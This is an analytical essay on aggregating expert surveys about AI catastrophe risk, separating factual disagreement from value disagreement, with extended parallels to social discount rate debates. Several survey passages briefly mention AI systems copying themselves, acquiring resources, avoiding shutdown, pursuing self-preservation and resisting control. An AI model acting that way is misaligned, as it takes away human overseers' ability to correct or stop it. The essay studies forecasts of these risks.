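The Condorcet jury theorem shows how much depends on the last two conditions. Suppose each person has a 60% chance of being right about whether a 1% risk is acceptable. If they judge independently, a majority of five is right 68% of the time and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. If each person has only a 40% chance of being right, the majority of 101 is right 2% of the time. If most people copy a few opinion leaders, the majority is no more reliable than a small group.

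It is hard to show that AI researchers, or any other group, meet these conditions. Analysts can't score past moral judgements the way they score forecasts. Many researchers also have similar educations and read the same authors, so a thousand of them may supply far fewer than a thousand independent judgements. The minister might reasonably take the survey as a prompt to look for arguments they have missed, but should give the numbers little weight.

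Someone who doubts that moral questions have right answers can still use the median, because Black's and Moulin's results need only preferences.

### Whose values should count

AI researchers' technical knowledge helps them estimate the chance of a catastrophe, but a pure value question already includes that estimate. Respondents only have to weigh the possible deaths against the benefits, and training in machine learning doesn't teach them how to do that. Similarly, a surgeon can tell a patient that an operation has a 2% risk of death, but knowing the figure doesn't entitle the surgeon to decide whether the risk is worth taking.

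The people who bear the risk also have a claim to be heard. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that deciding how much harm to human life is acceptable calls for democratic deliberation, and notes that governments have yet to agree on any such level for AI. The 272 experts in MIT's study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable to AI risks. Weighting people by their stakes, as Brighouse and Fleurbaey propose, would therefore give the public more weight than the experts.

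Experts may also have unusual values. People who choose to build AI presumably care more than average about what it could achieve, and many of them earn their living from it. ESPAI's answers on the preferred pace of AI progress are evidence of what researchers want, but not of what everyone else would accept. The security survey has a similar limit, since all its respondents were based in the United States. The benefits of "AI leadership" it asked about would go mainly to the leading country, while the ten million deaths could happen anywhere.

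The best argument for relying on experts' value judgements is that experts understand the options better. A member of the public may not notice that 0.1% is a hundred times 0.001%, or may picture a film plot when a question mentions losing control of AI. An expert who knows how such systems fail has a clearer idea of what they are accepting. Experts may also know of a cheap safeguard that would make the trade-off unnecessary.

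Experts' technical knowledge is a good reason to let them explain the options, but a weak reason to give their values extra weight, because they can share what they know. In a deliberative poll, a random sample of citizens hears from experts, discusses the question and then answers it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments with such polls are consistent with discussion making people's preferences more nearly single-peaked, which would also strengthen the case for reporting the median. If informed citizens still accept less risk than AI researchers do, technical knowledge is no longer a good reason to side with the researchers.

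## Finding out how much of a disagreement is about facts

Pooling works for forecasts, but value judgements need something closer to a vote, so a survey's organisers need to know how much of the spread in answers comes from each. The observer and agreement tests show which kinds of disagreement are possible on a question, but not which kind the respondents have. To learn that, researchers need more than one number from each person. They can ask for forecasts under stated conditions, have each side explain the other's case, have opponents argue for weeks, collect value ratings separately, or use statistics to divide the spread into factual and value components.

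### Pace and danger

Two people may estimate the risk differently because they expect AI to progress at different speeds, or because they disagree about how dangerous a given speed would be. *Conditional forecasts*, which assume that something has happened, can separate these two disagreements. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for such forecasts in a LEAP wave that ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. In the slow scenario for 2030, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid scenario it at least matches the best humans. The table gives the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity.

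| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

If *r* is the chance of rapid progress, and we leave out LEAP's moderate scenario for simplicity, a person's overall risk is

overall risk = r × (risk if rapid) + (1 − r) × (risk if slow)

Suppose Ulla gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Viktor gives it 60%, and both accept the median expert's figures for 2100. Ulla's overall risk is then 2.8% and Viktor's is 6.8%. They disagree only about the pace of progress, so they should agree by the end of 2030. Wanda agrees with Ulla about the pace but puts the risk at 5% if progress is slow and 40% if it is rapid, which gives 8.5% overall. Her total is close to Viktor's, but she disagrees with Ulla only about how dangerous each pace would be. If progress turns out to be rapid, the gap between Ulla and Wanda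 will grow from about 6 percentage points to 30.

Someone who accepts the median expert's figures must give an answer between 2% and 10%, whatever they believe about pace. Anyone who answers 25% must therefore disagree with the median expert about danger as well.

Measuring how much of the panel's own disagreement is about danger would take each expert's answers under both scenarios and their probability for each scenario, not just the medians. The written explanations give some idea. Optimists and pessimists both thought that faster progress is riskier because it leaves less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt protective rules before a larger one killed a tenth of humanity, which is a factual question about how governments will behave.

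Some of the disagreement was about what it means for AI to cause a catastrophe. The median expert attributed about 67% of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow. Experts who attributed a larger share to AI argued that it is becoming so entangled with everything else that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Two experts could therefore foresee the same war but disagree about whether to attribute it to AI.

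### An eight-week argument

In April and May 2023 the institute ran an *adversarial collaboration*, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*) chose 22 people because they held opposite views. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts who, in the XPT, had put the chance of AI causing extinction below 1% and had explained their reasons well. The eleven concerned participants were safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the researchers expected to put it above 10%. The researchers found them through staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project, and through a wider search. Because the researchers selected people for disagreeing, the gap between the groups does not show how divided experts are in general.

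The central question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for a million years. A future in which humans lived comfortably but had no power did not count, so participants couldn't give different answers merely because they valued human control differently.

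Participants read background material, made forecasts, argued on a private forum and held a video call with an opponent every two weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

| | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

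Even at the end, every sceptic gave a lower figure than every concerned participant. Much of the small change in estimates had little to do with the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the attention AI had begun to get from policymakers and the public after the release of GPT-4. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that would not meet the definition of catastrophe.

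One of four explanations Rosenberg and colleagues considered for the gap was that the two sides had not engaged properly or did not understand each other. In a final survey, participants listed the best three arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported the sceptics' view that extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for AI risk is mostly theoretical. The sceptics stated the opposing case about as well, including the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. The researchers call this moderate evidence against misunderstanding. A stronger test would have been whether members of each side could tell genuine statements of their own view from their opponents' imitations, without knowing who wrote them.

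The sceptics also attributed to the other side the argument that an extremely dangerous outcome deserves caution even if it is unlikely, though concerned participants seldom made this argument themselves. It is a value judgement, and accepting it does not make the outcome more likely. One sceptic wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another thought policy should be the same whether the chance of most people dying was 1% or 25%. People with very different forecasts may therefore agree about what to do.

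### Cruxes and longer-run expectations

The second explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test this, participants and researchers came up with about 250 possible *cruxes*, near-term questions whose answers would change participants' estimates of the long-term risk. Everyone then made conditional forecasts on the most promising ones.

One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median concerned participant gave this a 25% chance and the median sceptic 1%. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 to 21.5 percentage points, or by about 5%. If the answer were yes, the sceptics' median risk estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, but the concerned group's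 median would be 25%. Most of the disagreement is therefore not about whether AI will soon have these abilities.

The 5% figure covers a single question, not all near-term disagreement. Nobody asked participants how they would react to several surprises at once. Arithmetic also keeps the figure low. A sceptic whose estimate is 0.1% cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it above 1%, because a 10% chance of holding a 1% estimate already accounts for the whole 0.1%.

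More informative questions may exist. In a related project that Hadshar summarises, researchers looked for them by interviewing 24 people, most of them experts on AI and existential risk. Of the questions the interviews produced, those that resolve in 2030 were on average nine times as informative to superforecasters as popular AI questions on forecasting platforms.

Some impressive advances hardly matter to this debate. In 2023 the median concerned participant gave a 10% chance that AI would solve novel mathematical problems by 2030, and the median sceptic gave 20%. AI has since solved famous open problems. But when participants estimated the risk assuming AI would solve novel problems by 2030, the median was 20% for the concerned group and 0.12% for the sceptics, the same as their final medians overall. Both groups expected to learn much more from their peers. For example, the concerned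 group's median would be 6% if respected alignment researchers changed their minds about the risk, and 32% if they did not.

The third explanation, different expectations about the longer run, had more support. Sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and concerned participants gave 88%. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450.

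The Forecasting Research Institute also asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and very low well-being. The concerned group's median was 40% and the sceptics' was 30%. The groups seem to disagree more about when AI might do great harm than about whether it will. However, this question changed both the deadline and the list of outcomes, so we can't tell which change did more to narrow the gap. Asking about a less extreme outcome doesn't close the gap by itself, since the medians for AI killing more than 60% of humanity by 2100 were still 32% and 1%. The narrow definition also doesn't suit everyone who worries about AI. One reader of the institute's summary thought extremely bad outcomes were perhaps five times as likely as extinction.

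The last explanation was a difference in worldview. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals after humans arrived, and put more trust in theoretical arguments with several steps. These are disagreements about which evidence best predicts the future, so they concern facts rather than values. Full knowledge of the facts would settle them, even if no experiment possible today would.

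A disagreement that survives 80 hours of discussion can still be about facts, since scientists who disagree about research findings often don't change each other's minds either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* draws on 29 scholars who completed 13 adversarial collaborations, in which scholars who disagree do research together. When asked whether either side had changed its beliefs, about 34% of the scholars said yes, 24% said no and 41% said it was complicated.

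### Do sceptics know the arguments?

Many researchers may dismiss the danger because they have never studied it. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people who work in AI, of whom 111 responded. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety, and how far they agreed with nine statements about AI risk. Then they read one of four short texts and rated the statements again.

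The answers fell into two clusters. Some respondents saw AI as a tool that people can control, and tended to agree that future systems will have no goals of their own and that people can always switch them off. Others saw it as an agent that may resist control. Only 21% knew the safety idea of *instrumental convergence* well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or had only heard of it. Instrumental convergence is the tendency of systems with very different goals to pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation. Respondents who knew the idea better were less likely to say that catastrophic risks are overstated.

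That correlation was weak, at −0.23. Its square is 0.05, so differences in familiarity account for about 5% of the variation in that belief. They don't necessarily cause it, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to learn the vocabulary. The sample's ten or so safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through a safety fellowship, knew the terms and were much more worried than the others. They alone could have produced much of the correlation.

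Unfamiliarity with the arguments may explain why some researchers have never considered the risk, but it doesn't explain the views of the best-informed sceptics. Field suggests that scepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement with the arguments. If so, exposure to the arguments should reduce it. The texts had no clear effect on opinions, though they were short. The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration hardly changed their views either, even though they had received a long reading list and could summarise the case for concern.

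Field also asked when people should build AGI, and answers ranged from never to as fast as possible. This question mixes facts and values, and the answers varied with beliefs about control. Respondents rated their agreement, from 1 to 5, with the statement that we can always turn off badly behaved AIs. The average was 3.4 among those who wanted AGI soon and 1.8 among those who thought it should never be built. Beliefs about safety may determine what people want, or people who want AGI may persuade themselves that it is safe. We can't tell which from one survey. The statement that some AIs may deserve moral concern is closer to a value judgement than most of the others, and agreement with it was largely unrelated to the two clusters.

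### Looking for values in recorded arguments

In *Why They Disagree*, first posted in December 2025, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the sources of disagreement in existing podcast interviews. They used language models to analyse what guests said about AI in almost all of the first 493 episodes of Lex Fridman's podcast, which span April 2018 to March 2026. The models broke each argument into premises and labelled these as claims about current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions or values. The models then compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones and marked where the two contradicted each other.

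A contradiction is a *root* if it would remain after the speakers had settled the others. The table shows what the contradictions in three debates were about, but leaves out those about definitions. The figures are shares of root contradictions, except for the 33.4%, which is a share of all contradictions.

| Type of claim | Extinction risk | Jobs | AI companionship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causes | 40.1% | 37.8% | 42.3% |
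| Forecasts | 25.7% | 47.8% | 10.7% |
| Current facts | 19.0% | 7.5% | 6.9% |
| Values | 11.1% | 6.7% | 33.4% |

About 85% of the root contradictions over extinction are empirical, meaning they concern causes, forecasts or current facts. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun thinks catastrophic risks are manageable, while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether progress will be gradual enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure.

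Values were more prominent in the debate about companionship. Andrew Huberman does not dispute Eugenia Kuyda's evidence that conversational AI reduces loneliness, but he thinks human contact is preferable. The sample for this debate was small, and value disagreements were not significantly more common than expected from the number of value claims.

Speakers in the podcasts left 42.5% of their value premises implicit, compared with about 5% of their forecasts. Koçak and colleagues say their method recovers unstated premises by assuming that each speaker means to argue coherently. This works for a premise such as "extinction is bad", without which a warning about extinction makes no sense. It is much less likely to reveal *how* bad a speaker thinks extinction is.

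Farah and Hana, two of the invented respondents to the question about the pace of AI, make the same forecast. But Farah wants to slow AI down and Hana does not, because Farah considers a catastrophe much worse than Hana does. They differ only in the strength of their values. A search for contradictory statements might miss this difference, because both could sincerely say on a podcast that a catastrophe would be terrible.

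Koçak and colleagues also point out that the adversarial collaboration allowed months for hidden differences in values to emerge, and still traced the disagreement to forecasts and causal models. This is good evidence that the two sides disagree about facts, but the design made a value conflict hard to find, so it is weak evidence that they agree about values. The central question was a forecast with a precise definition, none of the four explanations was a difference in values, and the main results include no ratings of how bad the outcomes would be.

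Speakers may also choose arguments for their effect. Someone who wants AI quickly because a relative is ill, or because they own shares in an AI company, has good reason to argue in public that it is safe. Koçak and colleagues accept that people's stated arguments may not match the reasoning that led to their opinions. Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments and accepted 196 without reservation, which is evidence that the extraction was accurate but doesn't show what the speakers privately value. A direct test would be to have the same guests rate several outcomes numerically and check whether values inferred from their arguments predict the ratings.

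### Dividing the spread

When people give forecasts under several scenarios, analysts can calculate how much of the spread in their forecasts comes from each source of disagreement. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, using a survey of 69 economists and several other groups. Respondents gave probabilities for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and forecast economic growth overall and in each scenario.

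The calculation starts from the earlier split of variance into uncertainty within each forecast and disagreement between forecasters. It then divides each of these into a part about growth at a given pace of AI progress and a part about the pace itself.

Suppose Sanne gives rapid progress a 10% chance and expects 2% growth whether or not it happens. Tomas gives it a 30% chance and expects 6% growth if it happens and 2% otherwise. Even if they knew whether progress would be rapid, each would still be unsure about growth, with a variance of 4 (a standard deviation of 2 percentage points).

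- *Disagreement about growth at a given pace.* They agree unless progress is rapid. In that scenario Tomas gets three times Sanne's weight, because he gave it three times the probability, so their pooled expectation is 5%. The variance around it is 0.25 × 3² + 0.75 × 1² = 3. Rapid progress has an average probability of 20%, so this contributes 0.2 × 3 = 0.6.
- *Disagreement about pace.* Using the pooled expectations of 5% and 2%, Sanne's probabilities imply growth of 2.3% and Tomas's imply 2.9%. Each is 0.3 from the midpoint, so the variance is 0.3² = 0.09.
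- *Each person's uncertainty about pace.* The two scenarios differ by 3 points. Sanne's variance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 3² = 0.81 and Tomas's is 0.3 × 0.7 × 3² = 1.89, for an average of 1.35.

The last column of the table gives the results for the economists' forecasts of growth in 2030.

| Source of the spread | Variance in the example | Share in the example | Share among economists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own uncertainty about growth at a given pace | 4.00 | 66.2% | 78.7% |
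| Disagreement about growth at a given pace | 0.60 | 9.9% | 16.1% |
| Own uncertainty about pace | 1.35 | 22.4% | 4.9% |
| Disagreement about pace | 0.09 | 1.5% | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts reflects each economist's own stated uncertainty. Nearly all of the disagreement between them is about how fast the economy would grow at a given pace of AI progress, although they also disagreed considerably about the pace. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Karger and colleagues' finding is the opposite of an earlier analysis by Cunningham, which concluded that people disagree about the future of AI rather than about its economic effects.

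Economists who disagree about growth under slow progress may be disagreeing about ageing or trade, and the calculation cannot separate those differences from disagreement about what AI will do. The researchers also had to drop 11% to 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, because the fitted forecasts were inconsistent.

The shares also depend on the method. Sanne's overall forecast is 2% and Tomas's is 3.2%. If Tomas adopted Sanne's view of the pace, his forecast would fall to 2.4%, which closes two-thirds of the gap. If Sanne adopted his, her forecast would not change, because she thinks the pace makes no difference to growth. Pace therefore explains most of their disagreement or none of it, depending on whose view changes.

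### Adding values to the calculation

None of the four parts is a disagreement about values, because people can measure growth. But the survey also asked separately what certain policies would do and whether the United States should adopt them. The median economist expected more generous unemployment insurance to have no effect on growth or on the share of people in the labour force, yet 62% of economists supported it. Economists expected a job guarantee to raise that share more than any other policy on the list, but only 14% of them supported it, compared with 57% of the public.

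Those two forecasts don't determine which policies economists want, but the remaining disagreement isn't necessarily about values. Someone might oppose a job guarantee because they expect it to be wasteful or badly run, and the survey didn't ask for numerical forecasts of either.

To isolate values, researchers would need something that depends on them, such as how strongly each person favours slowing AI down. They would also need that person's forecasts of everything relevant and a separate rating of how bad each outcome would be. The simple rule for the pace question multiplies the forecast reduction in risk by the rating of a catastrophe. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the variance divides into parts:

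variance of log case = variance of log forecasts + variance of log ratings + 2 × covariance

Hana shares Farah's forecast but rates a catastrophe only a fifth as bad. Goran shares Farah's rating but expects only a quarter of the reduction in risk. Ivo has Goran's forecast and Hana's rating. In base-10 logarithms, the variance is 0.091 for the forecasts and 0.122 for the ratings, so 43% of the spread is about facts and 57% is about values. The covariance is zero because each forecast occurs once with each rating. In a real survey, people who expect more danger may also rate a catastrophe as worse, and the part of the spread that comes from this correlation can't be attributed to facts or values alone.

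The ratings would have to refer to outcomes described in the same detail to everyone. Otherwise, people who imagined different outcomes would appear to have different values. Surveys should also ask some questions twice, in different formats, because careless ratings add to the apparent disagreement about values, just as switching between percentages and "1 in X" can add to the apparent disagreement about facts. ESPAI already asks the same researchers for forecasts and preferences, so it could try this approach by adding a question about how much worse one described outcome would be than another.

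## Choosing a summary statistic by the kind of disagreement

When a disagreement is mostly about values, organisers may need a different summary from the one they would use for a disagreement about facts. Economists have taken this idea furthest in their long argument about the *social discount rate*, the annual rate at which a government marks down future benefits to compare them with today's costs. A benefit of $1,000 a century from now is worth $368 today at a rate of 1%, and $18 at 4%. Climate policy costs money now and mostly helps people much later, so the rate can determine whether a policy looks worthwhile.

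Economists disagree about the discount rate because of both facts and values. Some base it on a forecast of what safe investments will earn, and others on a value judgement about how much the welfare of people born later should count.

### Averaging discount factors

Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, derived one schedule of discount rates from an email survey of 2,160 economists. He asked "what real interest rate do you think should be used" for projects to limit climate change, where "real" means after inflation. The answers ran from −3% to 27%, with a mean of about 4% and a median of 3%.

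Weitzman didn't average the rates themselves. Each rate implies a *discount factor*, which is the value today of one dollar at a future date, and Weitzman averaged those. The combined rate is the constant rate that produces the same average factor:

R(H) = −(1/H) × ln[(1/n) × Σ exp(−H × rᵢ)]

where *H* is the number of years until the benefit arrives, *n* is the number of experts, *rᵢ* is the rate that expert *i* gives, and exp(−H × rᵢ) is that expert's discount factor.

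Suppose ten experts say the discount rate should be 1%, ten say 4%, and the benefit is 100 years away. The two discount factors are 0.368 and 0.018, which average 0.193. A constant rate of 1.64% gives the same factor. This rate is well below the mean of 2.5%, because after a century the 4% group's discount factor adds almost nothing to the average. The further away the benefit is, the closer the combined rate gets to the lowest rate anyone gave.

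### Ethical judgements or forecasts

Weitzman described the problem as uncertainty about which discount rate to use, but his formula treats the spread in economists' answers as permanent. If another 2,000 economists gave the same mix of answers, the combined rate would not change.

Freeman and Groom (2015), in *Positively gamma discounting*, argue that this makes sense only if the economists were giving ethical judgements. The question was ambiguous because "interest rate" suggests a forecast of what markets will pay, while the mention of climate change may have led respondents to think about duties to future generations. The survey also invited gut feelings and rough guesses, so respondents could have reached their numbers in many ways.

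If the answers were ethical judgements, asking more economists would measure the disagreement more precisely without reducing it. If they were forecasts of future interest rates, there is a true value to find, and independent errors partly cancel. The uncertainty that remains after *N* independent, unbiased forecasts has a variance of s²/N, where *s²* is the variance of the individual answers. When that uncertainty follows a normal (bell-shaped) curve around the mean answer *m*, the average discount factor is exp(−Hm + H²s²/2N). Converting this back to a rate gives

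R(H) ≈ m − H × s² / (2N)

For the twenty experts, *m* is 2.5% and *s* is 1.5 percentage points. Over 100 years the formula subtracts only 0.06 points, which leaves 2.44% and a discount factor of 0.087. The benefit is worth more than twice as much if the twenty answers are values than if they are forecasts, and the difference grows with time.

| Years ahead | Rate, if values | Rate, if forecasts | $1,000 today, if values | $1,000 today, if forecasts |
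|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.17% | 2.48% | $521 | $475 |
| 100 | 1.64% | 2.44% | $193 | $87 |
| 400 | 1.17% | 2.28% | $9.16 | $0.11 |

Freeman and Groom applied both treatments to Weitzman's data. Under the value treatment, the discount rate fell from 4% for the next year to 2.41% over 100 years and 1.27% over 400. Under the forecast treatment, it barely fell. They then valued several real projects. The forecast column below assumes that the 2,160 economists together knew no more than 12 fully independent experts.

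| Present value | If values | If forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Damage from one ton of carbon | $15.93 | $5.35 |
| Benefits of a British high-speed railway | £21.0 billion | £12.9 billion |
| Later costs of one case of teenage obesity | $20,767 | $13,560 |
| Dismantling old British nuclear plants | £45.0 billion | £37.6 billion |
| The same nuclear costs, 50 years later | £13.4 billion | £4.9 billion |

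The *social cost of carbon* roughly triples. A regulator would credit a policy with this amount for each ton of emissions it prevents, so many climate policies could pass the test on one reading and fail on the other. The assumption about independence matters much less. The cost under the forecast treatment is between $5.35 and $5.74 whether the economists count as 12 independent forecasters or as 1,000.

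### How secure the value formula is

A disagreement about values justifies averaging discount factors only under further premises, and Heal and Millner (2014) provide one set in *Agreeing to disagree on climate policy*. They consider only *pure time preference*, the rate at which people discount others' welfare just because it comes later, and they treat it as an ethical matter on which reasonable people differ, like the death penalty. They imagine dividing the world's consumption among people with different rates so that nobody could gain without someone else losing. Impatient people get more now and patient people get more later, so the patient have more and more influence over the distant future.

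If doubling someone's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to them, the group's discount factor is the average of its members' factors. For example, Nicholas Stern's report on climate change used a pure time preference of 0.1%, and the economist William Nordhaus used 1.5%. The rate for a group split evenly between them would start at 0.8% and fall to about 0.4% after a century.

That derivation describes people who share consumption among themselves. Weitzman's respondents were advising on a policy that affects everyone, and no one proposed dividing income among them according to their patience. Freeman and Groom also point out that a majority vote would pick the median rate, which doesn't fall over time. *Gamma discounters are short-termist* (Gollier 2016) shows that no social preference of the standard kind supports Weitzman's method in general. This objection also affects the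 forecast formula, which averages discount factors over the remaining uncertainty.

The precedent shows that the number of respondents should affect the result if they are making independent errors about one quantity, but not if they want different things. It does not support the broader claim that disagreements about values need one formula and disagreements about facts need another.

### Asking for the parts

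Weitzman's data can't show which kind of answer people gave, because each economist supplied only one number. In *Discounting disentangled*, Drupp, Freeman and colleagues (2018) therefore asked about the inputs to a discount rate separately. They contacted 627 researchers who had published on discounting, and 185 gave numbers. Respondents forecast economic growth and the safe interest rate, stated their own pure time preference, and said how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. They also recommended an overall rate and said how much weight a government should give to ethics relative to expected market returns.

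The median expert gave ethics 70% of the weight, and about 80% of the experts thought both ethics and market returns were relevant. An expert who relied only on market returns would typically recommend a rate two percentage points higher than one who relied only on ethics. If Weitzman's economists thought in a similar way, most of their answers combined the two, and neither of Freeman and Groom's treatments fits them exactly. Freeman and Groom recommend a mixed treatment when ethical answers contain a forecast, such as one of economic growth. This treatment makes the rate fall more slowly than Weitzman's formula does.

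Separate questions also exposed a problem with the usual theory. The simplest textbook formula is

discount rate = pure time preference + (loss of value as people get richer) × growth

When Drupp and colleagues put each expert's own answers into this formula, the mean result was about 3.5%, but the mean rate the same experts recommended was 2.3%. Only 36 of them recommended the rate the formula gave for their answers. Many explained that they had also considered things such as uncertainty about growth or the increasing scarcity of unspoilt nature. An AI survey that splits a mixed question should keep the overall question too. If respondents' forecasts and ratings don't reproduce their overall answers, the designer has probably left out something the respondents care about.

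The most useful idea to borrow may be asking respondents what range of answers they could accept. Recommended rates ran from 0% to 10%, but when respondents gave the lowest and highest rates they would be comfortable recommending, 77% had a range that included 2%. Only 9% recommended Nordhaus's overall rate of 4.5% or higher, though 31% could accept 4.5%. Drupp and colleagues concede that there is no agreed method of combining such answers, and they settle on 2% because it is the median, the most common answer and the rate acceptable to most. Analysts of an AI survey could likewise ask what range of catastrophe risks each person could accept, then look for a limit that falls within most people's ranges.

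People can agree on a rate for different reasons. A later survey, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*, found strong support for 2% among philosophers too, though on different grounds from the economists'. If growth turned out much slower than expected, the two groups might no longer want the same rate.

Governments also have to decide whether they are asking a factual or an ethical question before any formula can help them. *Discounting the Distant Future* (Heal, Kaufman and Millner, 2023) criticises the US Environmental Protection Agency for inferring its discount rate from market returns and so avoiding the ethical debate. Treating a partly ethical question as a forecast settles the ethical part without anyone having argued for the answer.

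### Why 1,500 researchers are not 1,500 independent readings

The distinction between errors and values also applies to AI surveys. A larger sample can bring the average forecast date for HLMI closer to the truth, but when the question is the highest risk people would accept, it can only measure their preferences more precisely.

But forecasting errors cancel only to the extent that they are unrelated. AI researchers draw on much the same evidence, so they tend to be wrong in the same direction. The *effective number of independent experts* measures how much this costs. If any two experts' errors have the same correlation *ρ*, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical, then *n* experts are worth

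N = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. The table shows the result for surveys of three sizes.

| Correlation between errors | 150 experts | 1,500 experts | 15,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 60 | 94 | 99 |
| 0.1 | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.0 |
| 0.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |

The effective number of independent forecasts can never exceed 1/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between forecasters' errors. With a correlation of 0.1, a survey of 1,500 researchers is about as informative as a survey of ten independent ones, and inviting ten times as many people adds almost no information. If each forecast of the HLMI date is typically off by 20 years, the average of the 1,500 forecasts would be off by more than six years, compared with about half a year if they were independent.

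Nobody can estimate the correlation between experts' errors from their answers alone, because an error that everyone shares doesn't change the spread. If every researcher's date is ten years too late, the dates are just as close together as they would be without that error. Freeman and Groom had the same difficulty with Weitzman's survey, so they tried a range of values for *N*. They also used a different pattern of correlation, in which experts with similar answers share the most error.

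ESPAI provides one indirect measurement of shared error. In 2023, its two formats for date questions gave central estimates for HLMI that were 17 years apart. Each group had hundreds of respondents, so independent errors would have nearly averaged out of both estimates. Whatever the true date is, one or both estimates must be off by at least eight and a half years, and a larger sample would not have removed that error.

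Forecasts that can already be checked also suggest shared errors. The superforecasters, members of the public and AI experts whom Todd scored all underestimated progress, so combining the three groups could not have cancelled the error. Those who expected too much were mostly heads of AI companies, and they were only slightly off. The direction of the error also varies with the subject, so an analyst can't just shift every forecast towards faster progress. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast in an earlier survey was about right on AI benchmarks for 2025, too low on AI companies' revenue and too high on how prominent AI would become as a public issue.

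Similar forecasts from different groups are weak evidence of accuracy for the same reason. The median expert, superforecaster and member of the public gave the Forecasting Research Institute nearly the same forecast for the longest software task that AI would complete by the end of 2026. All three groups had presumably seen or heard about the same recent progress, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among three independent forecasts would be.

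Recruiting people who make different mistakes helps much more than recruiting more people. Suppose we replaced half of the 1,500 researchers, whose errors have a correlation of 0.1, with 750 people from another field. If the new group's errors were also correlated at 0.1 with each other but uncorrelated with the researchers' errors, the typical error of the average date would fall from 6.3 years to 4.5. In practice, it is hard to find a group that knows enough about AI to be useful but hasn't been reading the same things as the researchers.

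### Testing "mean for facts, median for values"

The discount-rate debate suggests a convenient rule for AI surveys, which is to report the mean for factual questions and the median for value questions. Each half follows from certain premises.

The mean is a good summary of forecasts if everyone is estimating the same quantity, the errors are independent and average to zero, and very large errors are rare. When errors follow a normal curve, a survey that reports the median needs about 57% more respondents to be as precise as one that reports the mean. The median is a good summary of values if preferences are single-peaked and a majority ought to decide.

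The assumptions that justify using the mean often fail in AI surveys. When extreme answers, such as "never" to a question about dates, are more common than a normal distribution would predict, the median can be more precise than the mean.

Errors also don't always average out to zero. People who estimate small risks are often wrong by a factor rather than by a fixed number of percentage points. Suppose the true risk is 1%, and a third of the experts say 0.1%, a third say 1% and a third say 10%. As many are ten times too low as ten times too high, but the mean is 3.7%, and adding more experts who answer in the same proportions doesn't change it. The median and the geometric mean are both 1%.

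Some factual disagreements call for the formula that Freeman and Groom associate with values. Suppose ten experts think that advanced AI will bring a 1% risk of catastrophe every year, and ten think 4%. The chance of getting through a century without a catastrophe is exp(−100 × annual risk), the same expression as the discount factor. If all twenty experts are making independent errors about a single true rate, that chance is about 8.7%. But they may belong to two camps with rival accounts of how AI behaves, one of which is right. If each camp is equally likely to be right, the chance is the average of 36.8% and 1.8%, or 19.3%, as in Weitzman's calculation, and recruiting more members of either camp would not change it.

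The two treatments differ here only because the risk compounds over many years. For a one-off probability, such as the chance of extinction by 2100, expected loss is proportional to the probability. The ordinary mean is then appropriate whether the disagreement reflects rival accounts or independent, unbiased errors, so the tripling in the discount-rate paper does not indicate how much the choice would matter for ESPAI's headline risk.

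The part of the rule of thumb that concerns values conflicts with its best precedent. Weitzman's formula, which Freeman and Groom consider defensible for ethical answers, takes the mean of the discount factors, whereas the rule would use the median rate from Weitzman's survey. The table shows, for each choice, the present value of $1,000 received in a hundred years.

| Treatment of Weitzman's answers | Rate | Value today |
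|---|---|---|
| Mean of the discount factors | 2.41% | $90 |
| Median rate | 3% | $50 |
| Mean rate | 4% | $18 |

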